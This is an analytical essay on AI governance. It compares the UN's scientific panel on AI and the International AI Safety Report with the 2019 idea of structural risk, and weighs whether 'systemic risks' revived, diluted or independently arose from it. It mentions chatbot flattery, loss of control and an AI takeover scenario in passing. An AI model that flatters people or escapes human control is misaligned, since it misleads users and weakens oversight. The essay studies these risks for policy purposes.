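The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI now covers most of the topics that the International AI Safety Report dropped. Minkara, writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, says that the panel's members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and that it will report every year. The panel assesses opportunities as well as risks and, like the Safety Report, does not prescribe policy. Bengio, who leads the Safety Report, co-chairs the panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

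The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against (Euronews, 2026). Two Americans still sit on the panel because members serve in a personal capacity. The panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, a few days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI covers the dropped topics unevenly:

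- **Market concentration** gets the most detail. One company has at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain, including the design of AI chips (Nvidia). The three largest providers of AI models through online interfaces reportedly have over 60% of that market, a more direct measure than the cloud computing figure in the January 2025 edition.
- **The research divide** becomes a question of who can influence AI, as well as who can use it. The panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.
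- **Privacy** comes with an explanation of the incentives. The panel writes that AI rewards companies and governments for collecting, reusing and keeping more data. This is the mechanism from the 2019 article.
- **The environment** gets a short list of harms, including electronic waste and pressure on critical minerals. The panel notes that nobody measures these effects in a standard way, and it plans a separate brief on the subject.
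- **Copyright** comes up only in passing, for instance as a legal uncertainty that may deter investors.

The January 2025 edition gave the American share of notable AI models without showing who made the rest. According to the 2026 edition, American developers made 64.5% of the notable models of 2024 and Chinese developers made 24.2%. The panel's count for 2025 is 59 American models, 35 Chinese and 13 from everywhere else, or about 55%, 33% and 12%. China's share rose by nearly as much as the American share fell, and the rest of the world stayed at about 12%, so Kenya is probably no closer to making its own models.

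The panel has no category for systemic or structural risks. It arranges its findings under seven subjects, such as the economy and human rights. It uses both adjectives loosely, calling flattery by chatbots "a systemic risk" and referring to "structural risks" to the quality of public information. Even so, parts of the text are close to the 2019 argument. The panel suggests that countries could reduce risks by agreeing on shared standards, which would help prevent a "race to the bottom" between companies and between countries.

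In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), the critic Eryk Salvaggio thinks the panel pays too little attention to the people responsible. He approves of its statement that harm comes mainly from decisions about design and deployment, but objects that its definition of AI leaves out the people who develop and train the models. He expects this omission to carry over into policy. Rohin Shah had a similar worry about the word "structural".

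The two bodies overlap considerably. The panel cites the 2026 edition several times, and two panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to that edition. Both assess labour markets, cyberattacks and human autonomy. The panel's first thematic brief, described in the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is about loss of control, one of the International AI Safety Report's main subjects. A government that wants to know about emissions or surveillance now has to consult the panel, but it can consult both bodies on loss of control.

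The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's next annual report is due to inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, according to the page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. That report is unlikely to fill the largest gap left by the International AI Safety Report. The General Assembly's resolution limits the panel to the "non-military domain", so it can't assess how AI might make nuclear forces insecure.

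## Revival, dilution or a separate origin: the three arguments

When Bengio's team added systemic risks as a third category in May 2024, they may have revived the idea of structural risk, weakened it, or arrived at something similar from a different starting point. These possibilities partly answer different questions, namely where the team got the category and whether it covers what structural risk covered. The first is a matter of history, and the second depends on what the team put in the category.

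### Structural risk restored

The argument for revival goes roughly like this:

1. By late 2023 officials were concentrating on misuse and loss of control, and had no category for harm that involves neither a villain nor a fault.
2. The report's third category covers such harm.
3. Three of its six entries, on jobs, market power and privacy, concern harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe had called structural.
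4. Governments commissioned the report and nominated a panel to advise on it, which gave these harms a standing that an article on Lawfare could not.

The first and last premises are fairly safe, although the governments do not endorse the report's findings. The second is only partly true, because some entries, such as leaks of personal data, do require something to go wrong. The third is true but supports the argument less than it seems to.

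Suppose someone thinks, before seeing the list, that there is a 20% chance the writers drew on the 2019 article. Jobs, monopoly and privacy are such common worries that a list made without the article might well include all three. If the probability of that is 70%, compared with 90% for a list based on the article, then finding all three on the list raises the 20% to only about 24% (0.18 / (0.18 + 0.56)).

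A rarer shared item would be much better evidence. If a list based on the article had a 50% chance of including nuclear instability, and any other list had a 5% chance, finding it in the report would raise the probability that the report's list was based on the article from 20% to about 71%. Because the report's scope is limited, the absence of nuclear instability is weak evidence either way.

In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe credited the three shared topics to other researchers and added the observation that the mechanisms behind them were structural. A list of the topics without the mechanisms therefore revives only the part they credited to others. A defender of the revival argument can reply that the January 2025 edition explains the incentives behind market power and websites' decisions to block crawlers, even if it mostly leaves incentives out elsewhere.

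That edition also involved more social scientists, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had asked. Its senior advisers included the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, and it cites at least seven works on labour markets by Acemoglu and his collaborators. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe had singled out economics in their 2019 article as the field already paying attention to AI. They also wanted people who study how wars start without anyone intending them, who were less needed for a report that left out military uses.

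### From causes to subjects

The argument for dilution has three premises. The first is that structural risk is defined by how a harm comes about, while the report mostly groups systemic risks by subject area. The second is that this change lost the most distinctive parts of the 2019 idea, since the report omits strategic stability and treats races between developers only as something that makes other risks worse or harder to manage. The third is that the report deals mainly with technical ways to manage risk, although Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought structural risks often needed collective action. A minister who learns about the third category from the report will therefore see six policy areas and may miss what several of them have in common.

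This could make norms and institutions harder to create. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, creating one requires a shared definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw lines, technical means to monitor them, and political means to punish anyone who crosses them. If officials regard job losses and blocked websites as unrelated problems, they may not even reach a shared definition.

The obvious reply to the charge of dilution is that the International AI Safety Report was never meant to continue the risk triad. Its purpose was to summarise research on general-purpose AI, so the charge is a little unfair. Organising risks by subject also suits a summary of evidence. Economists can count jobs and engineers can estimate emissions, but nobody has a good way to measure how much AI raises the chance that a frightened government will escalate.

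A list may also be easier to act on. One of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own examples of successful cooperation is the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to phase out a list of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments didn't need a general theory of why companies make harmful chemicals, but they did need a rule that covered all the competing producers. A list of subjects doesn't tell a government which problems call for such a rule.

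The premise about remedies is also too strong. The January 2025 edition mentions some collective measures, such as tradable energy budgets and jointly funded computing centres. Some technical work, such as research on monitoring, also helps collective action.

These replies are a good defence of the writers. They are less reassuring about the minister, who may still overlook the incentives.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

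A week after the January 2025 edition came out, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology published *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025), which makes two criticisms that bear on the dilution argument. The first is that the report presents its risks "without broader reflection on how complete these lists are" and without explaining how the entries were chosen and negotiated.

This is a fair complaint. The edition states that it leaves out some societal impacts, but readers cannot tell why it includes copyright but not, for example, the decline of the free press.

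Dobbe's larger complaint is that the report treats safety in technical terms. His alternative is system safety, a discipline that has dealt with the dangers of software for decades, and he relies mainly on one of its pioneers, Nancy Leveson. She regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use a machine, the organisation that runs it and the rules they follow, so nobody can tell whether a model is safe by examining it alone. The glossary of the January 2025 edition defines a system more narrowly, as one or more AI models combined with components such as user interfaces or content filters, and defines safety as the avoidance of harmful outputs.

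Dobbe thinks this encourages people to confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it consistently does what it should, but reliability is neither enough for safety nor always necessary for it. Face recognition that works perfectly may still help someone persecute a minority. AI weather predictions are sometimes wrong, yet pilots can usually cope because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

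He also describes a "curse of flexibility". The strength of steel limits what a bridge engineer can build, but no physical limit stops a programmer from adding another function. The main limit is how much people can understand. When the software fails, competition and tight budgets favour a quick patch over a redesign, and each patch makes the software harder to understand.

Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case, because even its developers don't understand how the models work internally, and other companies build products on them. He would choose simpler systems for many safety-critical uses. He also objects to calling malfunctions that a developer could foresee "unintended harms", since the phrase can shift responsibility to users who had no realistic way to prevent them.

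*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) similarly argues for looking at how organisations work. It criticises the older "Swiss cheese model" of accidents for assuming that failures are random. In this model, each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes line up.

Suppose a developer has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, all three miss one dangerous request in 1,000 (0.1³). Now suppose that in one month out of ten the developer is rushing to release a product. Each safeguard misses 55% of dangerous requests in that month and 5% in the others, so its average is still 10%. But all three miss about 17 dangerous requests in 1,000 (0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017). An inspector who looked only at each safeguard's average would not notice the increase.

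The rush is the kind of structural cause that Zwetsloot and Dafoe saw behind the Uber crash, and system safety gives managers a practical way to look for it. Dobbe credits Bengio and his co-writers with recognising that competitive pressure weakens risk management. He also welcomes their mention of system safety but complains that they left it out of the executive summary.

Still, system safety would probably help more with the risks the report classifies as malfunctions than with those it classifies as systemic. A hospital can redesign its procedures around an AI tool because someone is in charge of it, while nobody is in charge of two rival nuclear powers or of all the newspapers that block crawlers. Leveson's approach is broad enough to include politics and the law, but the wider the system, the harder it is to find anyone with the authority to redesign it.

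### Systemic risks if AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University was a senior adviser to the January 2025 edition, and his colleague Sayash Kapoor was in its writing group. They give their own account of systemic risks in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They argue that AI will resemble electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform the economy over decades while people and organisations stay in control of it.

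Their list of systemic risks includes job losses in particular occupations, inequality, concentration of power, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and democratic backsliding, but not the environment or copyright. They describe these risks as "transcending the immediate effects of any particular AI system", which is close to the definition in the January 2025 edition.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give the risks a common cause, which that edition doesn't. In their account, people and organisations use AI to advance their own interests, and AI amplifies existing instabilities in society. Their precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanisation, harsh working conditions and inequality. This is close to a structural explanation, but self-interest alone doesn't make a risk structural, because it also drives misuse, as when a dictator uses AI to watch his critics.

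Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than catastrophic ones. They call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but only because they lacked measurements that later settled the question. More observation is unlikely, by contrast, to settle in advance whether a nuclear war will happen.

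Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's. She distinguishes a sudden AI takeover from an "accumulative" existential risk, in which smaller harms gradually weaken political and economic systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about gradual harm, but their explanation relies less on hostile actors such as cyberattackers, and they doubt it would threaten humanity's existence.

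#### When to expect a race

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay weakens one part of the dilution argument by giving reasons to think that races to neglect safety are not inevitable. When a vehicle fails, investigators can usually trace the harm to the product, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. But researchers still disagree about how much harm social media does, so TikTok could push its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and none of these companies suffered much from the consequences.

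The earlier game between two developers shows why tracing matters. If its rival was careful, a developer gained 1 by being fast and raised the accident risk from 2% to 8%. Suppose the developer loses 30 for each accident its haste causes, but only if investigators trace the accident. If they always succeed, a fast developer loses 0.06 × 30 = 1.8 on average, more than the 1 it gains. If they succeed one time in ten, it loses only 0.18 on average and is still better off being fast.

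Narayanan and Kapoor also see no straightforward reason for countries to race, because a country that regulates the use of AI badly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They point out that states had an arms race in nuclear weapons but not in nuclear power. This is a good argument about accidents from using AI, but it doesn't cover military AI, which was the subject of the most important examples in the 2019 article. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is a concern but set it aside.

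They also argue that reducing one risk can increase another. Licences for powerful models might keep them away from terrorists, but would also leave fewer suppliers and so create single points of failure, as Microsoft Windows was in the 2000s when computer worms spread through it. Sorting risks by subject makes this trade-off easy to miss, because terrorists come under malicious use and shared failures under systemic risks. Bengio and his co-writers partly made up for this with a separate section on how open-weight models affect every kind of risk.

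#### Too much breadth?

Someone who expects AI to become far more capable soon might make the opposite complaint, that a broad list distracts from catastrophe. In the 2026 post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens criticises Narayanan and Kapoor's essay rather than the report. oliviahelens suspects that the essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, and stresses that the world urgently needs better governance and progress on alignment.

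The page counts of the January 2025 edition would partly support the complaint. Systemic risks take up about 39 pages, malicious use 26 and malfunctions 22. The environment alone gets about 11 pages, one more than loss of control and two more than biological and chemical attacks. But page counts are a crude measure of emphasis, and the 2026 edition dropped most of these topics. The complaint also would not apply to structural risk as Zwetsloot and Dafoe described it, because their main example was nuclear war.

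### A list with other ancestors

The dilution argument assumes that the International AI Safety Report started from the idea of structural risk. According to the third argument, its list of systemic risks came instead from research on the harms of large models and from concerns governments already had, so the list would look much the same if the 2019 article had never been written.

One piece of evidence is an earlier three-way division that looks very like the report's. In July 2023, four months before the Bletchley summit, Maham and Küspert's *Governing General Purpose AI* divided the risks of general-purpose AI into unreliability, misuse and systemic risks. It traced systemic risks to the concentration of AI development in a few companies and to how quickly society was adopting the models.

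| Subject | Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) | Maham and Küspert (2023) | January 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Structure | Systemic | Systemic |
| Market power | Structure | Systemic | Systemic |
| Global divide | Not mentioned | Systemic | Systemic |
| Privacy | Structure | Unreliability | Systemic |
| Environment | Mainly something AI could help protect | No heading | Systemic |
| Copyright | Not mentioned | No heading | Systemic |
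| Bias | Accident | Unreliability | Malfunction |
| Nuclear instability | Structure | No heading | Not on the list |

The two earlier works each match three of the report's six systemic risks. Maham and Küspert's paper is closer to the report in other ways, since it is about general-purpose AI and calls its third category "systemic". These similarities make it more likely to be related to the report, but they don't show that Bengio's team used it.

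Maham and Küspert drew in turn on research into the ethics of language models. They cite the taxonomy of harms that Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2021, and a 2022 version, when they say that models can leak private data, that people may trust a humanlike chatbot too readily, and that the benefits may go mainly to those with good internet access, hardware and skills. All three concerns later appeared in the International AI Safety Report, which covered excessive trust in chatbots under human autonomy in 2026.

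AI's environmental effects had their own research literature. Dobbe cites a paper on AI and climate change that he wrote with Meredith Whittaker in 2019, the year of the Lawfare article. He also cites a 2024 paper on the costs of ever-larger models, whose first author, Gaël Varoquaux, was a senior adviser to the January 2025 edition. Copyright is probably on the report's list more because of lawsuits against AI developers than because of any taxonomy. The taxonomy by Uuk and colleagues can't be a source for the list, which appeared six months earlier.

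#### Shared authors and citations

The report is linked to both traditions through its writers. The writing group for the January 2025 edition included Ben Garfinkel, whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe had thanked, and Sam Manning, of Dafoe's former research centre. It also included Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and was first author of a long study of foundation models that Maham and Küspert cite on economic concentration. However, the list of writers for 2025 cannot show who chose the categories in 2024.

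Shared authors are weak evidence in any case. Dobbe notes that Bengio also chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice. The two documents define systemic risk differently even though Bengio had a leading part in both, so Garfinkel's part in one of them hardly shows that the report inherited its third category from 2019.

The citations slightly favour a separate origin. Where the International AI Safety Report defines systemic risks, it cites the AI Safety Institute's grants page, not the 2019 article. The article is also absent from references 500 to 706 of the January 2025 edition, which include most of the sources introduced for loss of control and labour markets. Those references do include Kasirzadeh's paper on accumulative risk, but the report cites it in the section on loss of control.

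*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the 2019 article among its sources, so researchers had not forgotten it. But the article's absence from one part of a long bibliography isn't strong evidence, and writers often pick up an idea without knowing who had it first.

The main objection to the third argument is that two groups can reach the same idea independently. Maham and Küspert wrote that misuse and systemic risks remain "even if a model is entirely trustworthy and reliable". Applied to systemic risks, this claim is almost the same as the first criterion for structural risk, that harm could happen without misuse or malfunction. A defender of the third argument can reply that Maham and Küspert attributed systemic risks to concentration and rapid adoption, and did not ask whether one company's restraint would make much difference. Their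 category therefore overlaps with structural risk but does not depend on it.

If the list has a separate origin, it is wrong to accuse Bengio's team of diluting the earlier idea of structural risk. But a minister who reads the list would still see six policy areas and have to work out which of them need a rule that binds everyone.
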